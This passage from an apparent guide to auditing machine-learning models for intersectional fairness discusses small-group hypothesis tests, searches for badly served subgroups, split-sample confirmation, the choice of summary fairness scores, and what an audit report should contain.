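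Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing biases the estimates towards less disparity and could make an auditor too optimistic. They urge auditors to examine confidence intervals as well as the estimates. Printing the raw result and the group's size next to the smoothed estimate also helps. If the raw and smoothed figures differ widely, the auditor should try to test more people from that group before relying on either.

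### Testing very small groups

An auditor may also want to know whether a group's own data are enough to establish a gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose method depends on the group's size. The test compares the group's selection rate with everyone else's, using the numbers of people selected and rejected inside and outside the group.

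If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor applies the usual standard-error formula. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian method: they start by treating every possible set of rates as equally likely, update this with the four counts, and draw many pairs of selection rates that fit the data. If the middle 95% of the differences between the paired rates excludes zero, the auditor flags the group.

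The difference is clearest in a group of two from the Adult data, both girls under 18 whose recorded race was "Other". The model predicted a low income for both. The usual formula puts their rate of high-income predictions between 19.2 and 20.4 percentage points below everyone else's, which is far too precise for a sample of two. Bootstrapping gives the same range, because every resample contains two low predictions. The Bayesian range runs from 19 points below to 49 points above.

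That range leans upwards only because the method starts by assuming that a 50% rate is typical. When Ferrara and colleagues started from rates in the training data instead, one version gave a range from 24 points below to 1 point above. The starting assumption matters a lot in a group of two, but in a group of 210 all the versions agreed to within about a point.

The researchers also worked out how bad a result has to be before the test can detect it. If the model rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least six people in a group of ten for the test to detect a disadvantage. If it rejects half overall, it must reject nine. If it rejects 90% overall, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in any group smaller than 35, even if the model rejects every member, because 35 people chosen at random would all be rejected 0.9³⁵ = 2.5% of the time anyway. Ferrara (2026) calls this range of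 sizes a "no-power zone" in his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their size-adaptive test with a fixed tolerance of 10 points on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, the fixed tolerance flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result in all of them. On the Adult data, the size-adaptive test detected a modest gap in a large group that the fixed tolerance missed.

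The published test checks one group at a time at the 5% level, so an auditor with many groups should add a correction such as Bonferroni. A very large group can also fail the test because of a gap too small to matter. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* addresses this by counting only the part of a gap that noise cannot explain. The score is 4 if the interval runs from 4 to 20 points, and zero if the interval includes zero. A group of two will almost always score zero, whether or not the model treats its members fairly.

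### Presuming the model fair or unfair

When a group is too small to show whether a model treats it fairly, the verdict depends on where the burden of proof lies. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to assign it. Both require the model to meet a minimum standard c in every group, such as 75% accuracy, but do not require equal accuracy across groups. A model with 95% accuracy for men and 80% for women could therefore pass.

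The optimist presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise. If m is the measured accuracy in a group of n people, the model fails when

m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) < c

in any group. The pessimist presumes that the model is unfair, and passes it only when

m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) > c

in every group. The figure 1.64 corresponds to a 5% chance of error in one direction.

If a model is right about 20 people in a group of 25, its measured accuracy is 80% and the standard error is 8 points, so the limits are 66.9% and 93.1%. With a standard of 75%, the optimist passes the model because the upper limit is above the standard, and the pessimist does not because the lower limit is below it. The optimist would pass a model that is right about at least 15 of the 25, while the pessimist would require at least 22, so the verdict on any score from 15 to 21 depends only on the presumption.

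Rearranging the pessimist's condition gives the number of people needed to certify a group:

n > 1.64² × m(1 − m)/(m − c)².

| Minimum standard | People needed if measured accuracy is 80% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 44 |
| 75% | 173 |
| 78% | 1,076 |
| 79% | 4,304 |

When the model makes no errors, the formula has the same weakness as before and would certify perfect accuracy from a single correct prediction. An exact calculation requires correct predictions for all of 11 people to certify 75% accuracy, because a model with 75% accuracy would get all 11 right only 4% of the time.

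With many groups, the optimist needs a correction such as Bonferroni, since each extra group is another chance of a false alarm. The pessimist needs no correction, because a model that falls short in some group can be certified only if that group passes its own test by luck, and the chance of this is at most about 5% however many other groups there are. The pessimist's problem is that a good model also has to pass in every group, which takes large samples. If the model's true accuracy is 80% in all 32 groups and the standard is 75%, an 80% chance of certification takes about 1,080 people in each group, or more than 34,000 altogether.

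Himmelreich and colleagues applied both approaches to 18 benchmark datasets and identified the group that determined each result. Under the pessimist's approach, that group had 12 or fewer people in six of the datasets. In one dataset, the group was a single person, for whom the formula gave a lower limit of −11% accuracy. Under the optimist's approach, the deciding group always had at least 27 people, because a tiny group can hardly ever cause a model to fail.

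The optimist's approach may therefore discourage an organisation from collecting data, since testing more people can only expose a problem that was previously too uncertain to count. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by giving models increasing amounts of data, and found that the optimist's score tended to rise. But they also retrained the models on the extra data, so better models may explain the rise. The experiment doesn't rule out the bad incentive for an auditor testing a finished model.

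They make a similar objection to Kearns and colleagues' weighting by group size. Suppose a model is right about 15% of one group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the organisation tests more people from that group until they make up 20% of the data, and overall accuracy stays the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 although the model is no worse.

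The pessimist's approach gives an organisation a reason to collect more data, and it suits decisions where an undetected failure could do serious harm. But it can also block a good model indefinitely if a group is very rare. Hispanic women over 80 make up six in every 5,000 patients, so an auditor sampling at random would need about 144,000 patients to find the 173 women required in the example. Even the 73,988 admissions in the full diabetes data would include only about 90. The auditor would do better to look for these women directly, for instance by asking several hospitals for the records of every such patient, and to list the group as unresolved until then.

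## Searching for badly served groups that nobody listed

An auditor can ask hospitals for more records of Hispanic women over 80 only if someone already suspects a problem with that group. The worst-served group may be one that nobody thought of, and checking every possible group soon becomes impractical. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) count 56,008,799 groups in a California census dataset with 12 protected attributes and 138,554 people. A computer could still check them all, but each new attribute with ten values multiplies the number of groups by 11, because a group can have any one of the ten values or include people with all of them. Five such attributes would bring the total to about 9 trillion.

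An algorithm can instead search for the worst-served group without measuring each one. But it can only combine recorded attributes, so people still need to choose carefully which attributes to record.

### Turning the search into a prediction problem

The best-known method comes from Kearns and colleagues. Their algorithm needs each person's protected attributes, the model's decision and, for error rates, the right answer. It doesn't need the model's other inputs, which a company may want to keep secret.

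The auditor begins by choosing a family of groups. The family can't include every possible set of people, because one of those sets would be everyone the model got wrong, and any imperfect model has a 100% error rate on that set. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues define groups with a points system. Each attribute adds or subtracts points, and everyone above a cutoff belongs to the group. For example, one point for being Black, one point for being a woman and a cutoff of one and a half define the group "Black women". Age or income can also earn points, which makes the number of possible groups infinite.

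The algorithm then looks for the group with the largest weighted gap, which for selection rates is

(group's share of all people) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|.

To turn this into a prediction problem, we give each person a number equal to 1 if the model selected them or 0 if it didn't, minus the overall selection rate. The sum of these numbers over a group, divided by the total number of people, is the group's weighted gap, with a minus sign if the model selects the group less often than average. Suppose a model selects 500 of 1,000 applicants, but only 40 of the 200 people in one group. The 40 count +0.5 each and the other 160 count −0.5 each, which adds up to −60. Dividing by 1,000 gives −0.06, which matches the size given by the formula, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

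The worst group is therefore the one that includes as many rejected people and as few selected people as possible (or the reverse). Finding it means predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. In the example, a rule that predicts rejection for everyone in the group and selection for everyone else is correct for 160 + 460 = 620 people, or 62%. If the model selected every group in the family at the same rate, no such rule could do better than 50%.

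An auditor can therefore use ordinary prediction software. Kearns and colleagues use linear regression, which estimates each person's number from their protected attributes. The group consists of everyone whose estimate is above zero, and a second run with the signs reversed looks for groups that differ in the opposite direction. For false positive rates, the algorithm does the same using only people whose true answer is negative.

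The search is half of a training method. In each round, it identifies the worst group it can find, and training then penalizes the model for that group's gap. On data about crime in US communities, this produced a range of models, from one with an error rate of about 21% and no measured unfairness to one with an error rate of about 12% and a weighted gap of 0.025. Predicting low crime everywhere would give an error rate of about 30%.

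### What the search can miss

If the algorithm finds a badly served group, anyone with the data can check the gap by counting, but if it finds none, the model may be fair or the search may have missed one.

Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can find unfairly treated groups in a manageable time on every dataset, even if the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Their proof relies on an earlier result that finding a points system that matches 51% of the decisions can be intractable, even when one such combination matches 99% of them. These results concern the worst possible datasets, and real ones may be much easier.

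Linear regression is fast, but it isn't guaranteed to find a badly served group, even in a simple case. In the earlier example of errors that cancel out, the error rate was 18% for Black women and white men and 2% for Black men and white women. A regression on race and sex shows no effect for either, so it gives everyone the same estimate and identifies no group, even though Black women are in the family of groups being searched. The auditor could add a column for being both Black and a woman, but that would mean listing the combination in advance.

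Němeček and colleagues used a slower method, mixed-integer optimisation, which can prove that no group in the family is worse than the one it found. They tested it on samples of 50,000 people from five California census datasets. It produced this proof for groups defined by combinations of attribute values. It ran out of time for groups defined by points, but still consistently found larger weighted gaps than Kearns and colleagues' regression. An audit using the regression could therefore pass a model that is unfair by the audit's own standard.

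In *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) caution that optimisation software gets some of its speed from shortcuts and rounding, so it may be wrong even when it reports that no badly served group exists. They give an algorithm that is guaranteed to get as close to the worst group as the auditor likes in a manageable time, but only if the attributes follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and every group is half of the population.

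Hsu and colleagues show that the problem becomes intractable again if the groups can be of any size, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. Even determining whether a badly treated group exists is then too hard. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the result to groups of half the population if the permitted error has to shrink as the number of attributes grows. The guarantee is of little use in a demographic audit, since sex and ethnicity don't follow bell curves and finely defined groups are much smaller than half the population.

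### The dispute over weighting by size

Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weight on group size gives small groups almost no protection. If the tolerance is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data can never make the model fail, because the weighted gap stays below 0.01 even if the model is wrong about all of the group's members and right about everyone else. A group one-tenth the size of another can have a gap ten times larger before the model fails. Disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so the standard may be lowest for the people it is meant to protect.

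They also argue that the weight discourages data collection. In the example from the previous section, increasing a group's share of the data from 1% to 20% raised its weighted gap from 0.007 to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as 0.014). With a tolerance of 0.05, the result would change from a pass to a fail.

Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in benchmark datasets. A small group's weighted gap usually grew when they added data only for that group, but stayed about the same or fell when they added data for everyone in proportion. The problem therefore arises mainly with targeted sampling, which is the best way to measure a rare group. An auditor can avoid the problem by weighting the gap by the group's share of the population instead of its share of the test set.

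That doesn't answer the first objection, to which Kearns and colleagues give a statistical reply. A search that ignored size would mostly return noise from tiny groups. In a test set of 10,000 people with an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points for a group of 100 and about 0.6 points for a group of 5,000. Weighting by group size reduces these to 0.04 and 0.3 points. The weighted gap can therefore be estimated precisely for groups of every size, and the amount of data needed to estimate all the gaps at once depends on the complexity of the family of groups, not on the number of groups in it. Hsu and colleagues call the weight a concession to the unreliability of small samples.

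This is a good reason to use the weight in a search, but it does not show that a large gap matters less when it affects fewer people. An auditor can use the weighted gap to find candidates, then report each group's size and unweighted gap. An auditor who reports a pass should also state the size below which no group could have failed.

### Multicalibration

Many models estimate a risk instead of making a decision. A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. Multicalibration requires this to be approximately true at every level of risk and for every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. Suppose a model assigns a 30% risk to 1,000 patients, and 300 of them fall ill. If these patients include 100 women over 80, and 50 of those women fall ill, the model is calibrated for the 1,000 patients as a whole but badly underestimates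 the risk for the older women.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2017, independently of Kearns and colleagues, who describe it as a counterpart to their own definition. The method for training a multicalibrated model also relies on finding groups that violate the condition, so it faces the same computational difficulty. Multicalibration suits an audit of risk scores, but accurate scores don't ensure equal error rates, as the earlier hospital admissions example showed.

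### Newer search tools

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) introduces Conditional Bias Scan. The auditor names one protected class, such as Black defendants, and the software compares subgroups of that class with similar people outside it, for example Black men with other men. The software starts with a random subgroup and adjusts one attribute at a time, keeping the values that give the strongest evidence of bias, until no change strengthens that evidence. It then repeats the search from other random subgroups.

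The scan scores the evidence of bias in a group by how much better the group's data fit a raised (or lowered) rate than the rate expected without bias. This score favours small groups with large gaps more than Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap does. Suppose the expected error rate is 20% in a dataset of 10,000 people. A group of 100 with a 60% error rate scores about 38, while a group of 4,000 with a 22% error rate scores about 5. Their weighted gaps are 0.004 and 0.008, so the weighted gap ranks the larger group as worse.

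Boxer and colleagues applied the scan to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44% of Black men high risk, compared with 19% of other men. The figures for all Black defendants and all others were 42% and 20%, so the scan found a gap only 3 points wider than the one already known. A less predictable finding concerned age. COMPAS scores were well calibrated across defendants aged 25 and over and younger defendants as whole groups, but older men with at most five prior offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and scores.

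The researchers also planted biases in 100 partly artificial datasets. Conditional Bias Scan identified the affected people more accurately than Kearns and colleagues' algorithm, though the planted groups were the kind the scan looks for. Its advantage shrank when the bias affected the whole protected class. Some versions of the scan also flagged groups with a higher outcome rate, even though the predictions for them were accurate.

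Most search tools require the auditor to sort ages into bands first, and a badly placed band can hide a problem. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) needs no bands. It orders people by age and keeps a running total of the model's errors, each measured relative to the average error. If age makes no difference, the total stays near zero. If the model overestimates for younger people, the total climbs and then falls back, and its peak shows where to split the group. FairTree then repeats the test on each part. It also distinguishes predictions that are consistently too high or too low from predictions that are erratic, which may be a sign of too little training data.

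Debelak tested FairTree on the Adult income data after adding a large constant error to the predictions for people under 25 and random noise for people working more than 55 hours a week. FairTree detected both problems. When he sorted ages into ten-year bands, it placed the split at 35 instead of 25. Because he added these errors himself, the test shows that the method can work but doesn't measure bias in a real model.

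He also simulated essay scoring with 500 essays, 50 of them by non-native speakers. When the scores for those 50 were off by half a point, the better version of FairTree identified the cause 93% of the time. In a similar simulation with an error half as large, it detected a difference only 32% of the time.

*CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) tests models that guess a person's gender, and crosses labels such as race and age with lighting, image quality and accessories such as glasses. Software can measure brightness and sharpness from the photo, so including them requires no further personal information. CIFA measures every combination that has enough images and ranks the results, so it works only when there are few enough combinations to go through.

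On UTKFace, a public set of face photos, one model was 92.3% accurate overall and 86.6% accurate in the worst group defined by photo conditions alone. Accuracy fell to 65.9% in the worst group defined by both demographic labels and photo conditions. On CelebA, another public face dataset, accuracy dropped less, from 98.9% to 91.4%. Aslam and colleagues don't state the minimum group size. The smallest group that could produce their exact figure of 65.91% has 44 images, and a 95% interval for a group of that size would run from 51% to 78%.

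These tools differ in whether they would catch errors that cancel out, as in the example of Black women and white men.

| Method | How it forms groups | Would it find the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues' regression | Points for each attribute | No, unless the auditor adds the combination as an extra column |
| Němeček and colleagues' optimisation | Combinations of attribute values | Yes |
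| Conditional Bias Scan | Subgroups of one protected class | Yes, by comparing Black women with white women |
| FairTree | One split at a time | No, because neither race nor sex alone justifies a first split |
| CIFA | Every combination on a list | Yes, if the auditor crosses race with sex |

An auditor who uses FairTree or a plain regression should therefore also cross the most important axes directly.

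### Searching on one half and confirming on the other

A search through thousands of groups will nearly always find one that looks bad. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate in each of 1,000 groups, and the auditor tests 50 people from each. The worst group will typically have about 13 errors, or 26%. Its p-value would be about 0.001 if calculated as if the auditor had tested only that group.

The remedy is to split the test data randomly in half before looking at any results. The auditor searches one half freely, writes down the definition of the worst group and the metric, and then measures that group in the other half. In the example, the second sample of 50 should contain about 5 errors, because chance is unlikely to raise the group's error count again. If the auditor requires at least 10 errors to confirm a problem, a group with a true error rate of 10% would reach that number only 2.5%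 of the time, compared with 84% for a group with a true rate of 25%.

An auditor who selects several groups from the search for testing needs to correct for the number of groups tested, but not for the thousands searched. With five groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of errors required from 10 to 11. A group with a true error rate of 25% would reach that threshold 74% of the time.

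All of one person's records should go into the same half. Otherwise, errors on one person's unusual voice or face could suggest a badly served group in the first half and then appear to confirm it in the second. If the auditor changes the group's definition after seeing the results from the second half, confirming the new definition requires new data.

Researchers often don't check the worst group they find on separate data. Kearns and colleagues used all 1,994 communities both to find their worst group and to measure its gap of 0.26, and Aslam and colleagues report no check of their worst group on separate photos. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the UTKFace result. If the group has 44 images and the model's true accuracy for it is 92%, a score as low as 65.9% would occur about once in 1.2 million tries. But the true accuracy is probably higher than 65.9%, because the researchers picked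 the lowest of many scores. Němeček and colleagues did test on separate data, and found that models trained to keep every group's weighted gap within a limit often exceeded it for new people, though mostly by less than half of the limit.

Splitting the data leaves only about 20 people for each step when a group has 40. Conditional Bias Scan instead uses a permutation test, which repeats the search on shuffled data with no real bias and checks how often the worst group there looks as bad as the one found in the real data. This test uses all the data and accounts for the search, but the measured gap is still likely to be larger than the true gap.

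For a small group, it is often better to search the existing data and then collect new cases from the group the search identifies. If a search of a city's helpline records suggests that the software fails women over 60 who call from mobile phones, the city could check the transcripts of the next 200 calls from that group.

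## Turning many group results into a verdict

An auditor may have an error rate for each of 32 groups and still not know whether the model should pass. Those groups form 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 pairs to compare, and a company choosing between five models would have 2,480. Someone has to turn these comparisons into a decision, usually with the help of a single score.

### What a single score leaves out

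Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, explain that organisations want one fairness score to choose between models, audit them and check that they comply with policy, often in automated workflows with little human review. Training methods that try to reduce unfairness also need a single number to minimise. Public health agencies have similar needs. According to WHO's *Chapter 19. Assessing inequality using summary measures of health inequality*, a single number makes it possible to rank countries by internal inequality and track each one over time.

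The usual score is the largest gap, which is the highest group result minus the lowest. Monnier and colleagues found that most work on intersectional fairness uses some version of this worst-case measure without discussing alternatives. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that the measure is also widespread in speech recognition tests.

The largest gap between groups depends on only two of them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of true positive rates for three groups.

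| True positive rates | Largest gap | Average gap between pairs | Average shortfall from the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The middle group is far worse off in the first row, but the largest gap is the same in both rows. Averaging the gaps between all three pairs doesn't distinguish the rows either. With three groups, the two smaller gaps always add up to the largest one, so the average is always two thirds of it.

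The last column does separate the two cases. It is one of the measures that WHO uses for health inequality, and for n groups it equals

[(best − rate₁) + (best − rate₂) + … + (best − rateₙ)]/n.

### Comparing, weighting and combining

Monnier and colleagues divide the construction of a score into three steps: comparing the groups, optionally weighting the gaps, and combining the gaps into one number.

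An auditor can compare each group with every other group or with the overall rate. The overall rate mostly reflects the largest group, so Wang and colleagues warn that minorities will usually appear to deviate most. Suppose a model is correct for 80% of a group that makes up 90% of the data, and for 60% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 78%, which is 2 points from the majority's accuracy and 18 points from the minority's. If the auditor compares pairs of groups, Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the pairs for a reason, as social scientists do when they compare working-class women with working-class men.

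The auditor also has to choose whether to compare groups by difference or by ratio. Error rates of 2% and 4% are 2 points apart, as are rates of 20% and 22%, but the first pair has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 1.1. If the auditor reports accuracy instead of errors, the first pair becomes 98% and 96%, and the ratio falls to about 1.02. WHO's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* recommends reporting both differences and ratios because they can move in opposite directions. In Rwanda, for example, the difference in teenage birth rates between the poorest and richest fifths of the population shrank between 2015 and 2019, while the ratio grew.

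Weighting gaps by group size, as Kearns and colleagues' search does, limits noise, but an auditor may prefer to give small groups more weight because they are more likely to be overlooked. The choice can change the result a lot even when every figure is reliable. WHO compares childhood vaccination coverage in Ethiopia's regions with coverage in the capital, Addis Ababa, which was the highest. In 2000 the average shortfall was about 49 percentage points with regions weighted equally and about 60 with regions weighted by population, because three regions with low coverage had 89% of the population.

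The auditor can combine the gaps by adding them, taking the largest, or counting how many exceed a tolerance. Squaring the gaps before adding them gives large ones more influence. Mutual information instead measures how much a person's group reveals about the model's decision, without the comparison step.

### How two scores can rank the same models differently

Suppose two hiring models have the following true positive rates in four groups of equal size.

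| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Largest gap | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 5 points |
| Model B | 85% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 15 points | 11.25 points |

Model B looks fairer when judged by the largest gap, and model A looks fairer when judged by the average shortfall. Both calculations are correct. Qualified people in groups 1 and 4 are better off with model B, while those in groups 2 and 3 are better off with model A. An employer who reports only one score has in effect decided which groups' interests to put first.

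Weighting groups by size can make the contrast stronger. If group 4 makes up only 2% of the qualified applicants and each applicant counts equally in the score, model A's average shortfall falls to 0.4 points, although the model still misses 40% of the qualified people in that group.

Monnier and colleagues found similar reversals with real data. They trained seven standard models on the Adult income data and compared true positive rates across ten groups defined by race and sex. Each model was the fairest by at least one score. A support vector classifier ranked fairest by the size of its largest gap, but least fair by every score that counted gaps above a tolerance. Some groups are very small and the rankings have no margins of error, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

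They also generated 1,000 random sets of group results and ranked them by several scores. The rank correlations between scores, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. At 0.49, two scores differ on which of two models is fairer roughly a quarter of the time. Real models don't produce random results, so these figures may not apply to them exactly, but the choice of score probably matters more in a finer audit.

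### Choosing a score

Monnier and colleagues advise deciding which pattern of harm would be worst in a given setting, then choosing a score that penalises it. They describe three patterns, which these invented rates illustrate.

| Pattern | Rates in four groups | Largest gap | Largest distance from the average | Average distance from the average | Pairs more than 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
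| One group far behind | 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 80 points | 60 points | 30 points | 50% |
| Two blocks | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 80 points | 40 points | 40 points | 67% |
| Steady spread | 90%, 60%, 40%, 10% | 80 points | 40 points | 25 points | 100% |

The largest gap treats all three patterns alike, while each of the other scores picks out a different one as the worst.

Monnier and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts reoffending, where the main concern is jailing people unnecessarily. They would look for severe gaps in false positive rates by measuring the share of pairs of groups whose gap exceeds a high tolerance. For income data, where they are more concerned about widespread inequality, they would add up all the gaps in selection rates.

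But counting pairs works poorly when there are many groups. One badly served group among four accounts for 3 of the 6 pairs, but one among 32 accounts for only 31 of the 496, or 6%. Averages have the same weakness. If one group is 20 points behind 31 groups with equal results, the average shortfall is only 0.6 points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* sets gaps that could be due to chance to zero and then averages over groups, so one proven gap can have little effect on the average when most groups have none. The largest gap isn't diluted this way, but chance inflates it more as groups become smaller and more numerous. An auditor who reports an average should also name the worst group and give its result.

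Publishing several scores makes it harder to use one favorable score to hide differences between groups. For each face recognition algorithm, NIST reports the worst group's error rate divided by the best group's, the worst group's rate divided by the average, a measure of spread, and the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between groups divided by the average rate. The ISO/IEC (2024) biometric testing standard also includes a measure based on the Gini coefficient.

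If one score decides whether the model passes, the auditor should choose that score before seeing the results. Otherwise a company could pick the model it wants and then find a score that ranks that model first. This would have been possible for any of the seven models trained on the Adult data.

### Which group comes last

The largest gap between groups would not change if Black women and white men swapped results. Wang and colleagues object that a measure of intersectional fairness should consider which groups have a history of disadvantage. They propose reporting how the groups rank as well as the gaps between them.

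They tested this on their Californian income task, with four groups made by crossing race (Black or white) with sex. For each training method, they recorded each group's rank on true positive rate, from 1 (highest) to 4 (lowest), averaged over five runs. They followed the groups with the lowest and highest base rates, the smallest and largest shares of people who had a high income.

| Training method | Largest gap | Rank of the group with the lowest base rate | Rank of the group with the highest base rate |
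|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 13.9 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Reweighting the training data | 2.8 points | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Adjusting the cost of errors | 3.0 points | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Foulds and colleagues' penalty | 4.7 points | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Kearns and colleagues' algorithm | 6.7 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Random mixture of models | 18.2 points | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Four of the five fairness methods shrank the largest gap, two of them to about 3 points. But with every method, the group with the lowest base rate still ranked below the group with the highest.

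A consistent order of groups across models matters because small disadvantages can accumulate. If a qualified person applies to 20 employers and each employer's model is 3 percentage points less likely to select members of her group, she can expect 0.6 fewer selections. If different models disadvantaged different groups, gains at some employers would tend to offset losses at others.

When there were more than four groups, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the groups' ranking by base rate and their ranking by true positive rate. In one comparison on the income data, this correlation was statistically significant for five of the six methods. Kearns and colleagues' algorithm had the smallest maximum gap between groups in that comparison, but reweighting did best at reducing the correlation.

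A rank doesn't show whether a group came last by half a point or by 30, and in small samples the order may be due to chance. As in the earlier hospital admissions example, a group with a lower base rate can also have a lower true positive rate even if the model estimates everyone's chances accurately. The ranking is therefore a useful addition to the gap, as Wang and colleagues intend, but can't replace it.

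### Equal results or a minimum standard

A model can improve its score on any measure of equality without helping anyone. If model B's true positive rate for group 1 fell from 85% to 70%, it would match the rate for the other three groups and the gap would be zero. *M²FGB* (2025) calls the assumption that closer results are always better a main drawback of gap-based measures. It instead trains models to limit the harm to the worst-off group.

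The optimist's and pessimist's tests from Himmelreich and colleagues use a minimum standard instead of equality. They draw on sufficientarianism, the view in moral philosophy that justice requires everyone to have enough, not the same amount. Under a minimum standard, making the model worse for one group can never turn a fail into a pass, whereas a company can pass a test of equal selection rates by rejecting people it knows to be qualified.

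But a minimum standard needs a defensible number, and it allows large gaps above that number. If men and women compete for the same jobs, women have good reason to object to a model that finds a much larger share of the qualified men than of the qualified women, even if it meets the minimum for both. Equality therefore suits decisions that distribute something scarce, such as jobs or university places, because an advantage for one group comes at the expense of another.

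A minimum standard suits services in which a good result for one person doesn't make anyone else's worse. If a helpline's software transcribes 99% of calls correctly for one group and 97% for another, making it less accurate for the first group would not help the second. A minimum is also easier to apply to many groups, since each group's result depends only on its own members, while the largest gap depends on the groups with the best and worst results.

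Some uses call for both rules, since a model that is equally bad for everyone would pass a limit on gaps alone. US regulators have drafted a combined rule for pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a nonbinding draft, responds partly to concerns that skin pigmentation affects the devices' accuracy. According to Medical Brief, the draft tightens the overall accuracy requirement enough that many devices that used to pass would now fail. It also limits the difference in average error between people with light and dark skin to under 3.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is between 70% and 85%, and to under 1.5 points when it is above 85%.

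### Harm beyond the sum of separate effects

Harm to Black women is additive if it equals the separate effects of race and sex added together. It is non-additive if there is also an interaction, like the one between skin type and sex in IBM's face analysis product. For error rates, the interaction is

r(Black women) − r(Black men) − r(white women) + r(white men).

Here are three invented models, tested on groups of equal size.

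| Error rates | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive harm | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 0 points |
| Extra harm to one group | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Effects that cancel on each axis | 15% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 20 points |

The largest gap is 10 points in every row, so it cannot show which kind of harm is present. A single-axis audit would find a 5-point gap for race and another for sex in the additive case, but no gap for either in the last case.

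The difference can matter in court. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, point out that someone harmed only by a combination of attributes may have no claim if a court considers one attribute at a time, as in the General Motors case, whereas someone who suffers additive harm can complain about each attribute separately. They cite *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, where they say age and sexual orientation together caused a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone.

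To test whether common measures detect non-additive harm, the researchers simulated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions. One set had no discrimination, one had discrimination on a single attribute, one had additive effects of race and sex, one had only an interaction between them, and one had both additive effects and an interaction. They applied four measures, including ratios between groups' approval rates and Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap. The measures were higher for additive harm than for the interaction alone, and highest for the two together. Strengthening either kind of harm raised the measures in much the same way, so a high value did not indicate the cause.

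Kanubala and Valera's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the measures are more sensitive to additive harm. They set the strength of each effect, so the additive data may simply have contained larger gaps. They also rescaled each measure so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0, which makes the near-zero scores for the data without discrimination unsurprising. Their simulated interaction harms only people with both attributes, as in the second row of the table. This also creates gaps on each axis, but their formal definition of intersectional discrimination requires those gaps to be zero, as in the third row.

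Their other conclusion, that the measures cannot separate the two kinds of harm, follows from the arithmetic in the table. An auditor who needs to tell them apart should calculate the interaction directly. This takes a lot of data, because the estimate combines the noise from four groups. With 100 people in each, the 10-point interaction in the second row would have a standard error of 6.6 points, too large for a reliable finding.

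The answer also depends on whether the effects are assumed to add or multiply. In the first row, they add in percentage points. If they multiplied instead, the expected rate for Black women would be 10% × 1.5 × 1.5 = 22.5%, and their actual rate of 20% would be lower than predicted. Kanubala and Valera would like future measures to trace how each attribute causes the outcome, which requires assumptions that can't be derived from a table of error rates.

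The kind of harm may affect the remedy, but it shouldn't decide whether the model passes. Black women face a 20% error rate in both of the first two rows, even though the first has no interaction.

### What the report should contain

The results table should list every group with its size, result and margin of error. For example, a city that allows its helpline software to fail on at most 12% of calls might publish this table, based on one call per person.

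| Group | Callers | Failed calls | Failure rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All callers | 3,000 | 240 | 8.0% | 7.1% to 9.0% | Pass |
| Asian | 600 | 70 | 11.7% | 9.3% to 14.5% | Unresolved |
| Chinese | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 3.5% to 10.2% | Pass |
| Indian | 200 | 18 | 9.0% | 5.8% to 13.8% | Unresolved |
| Korean | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 15.0% to 26.1% | Fail |
| Korean women over 60 | 14 | 3 | 21.4% | 7.6% to 47.6% | Unresolved |
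| Ethnicity not given | 150 | 27 | 18.0% | 12.7% to 24.9% | Fail |
| Hmong | 0 | – | – | – | Not assessed: no callers in the sample |
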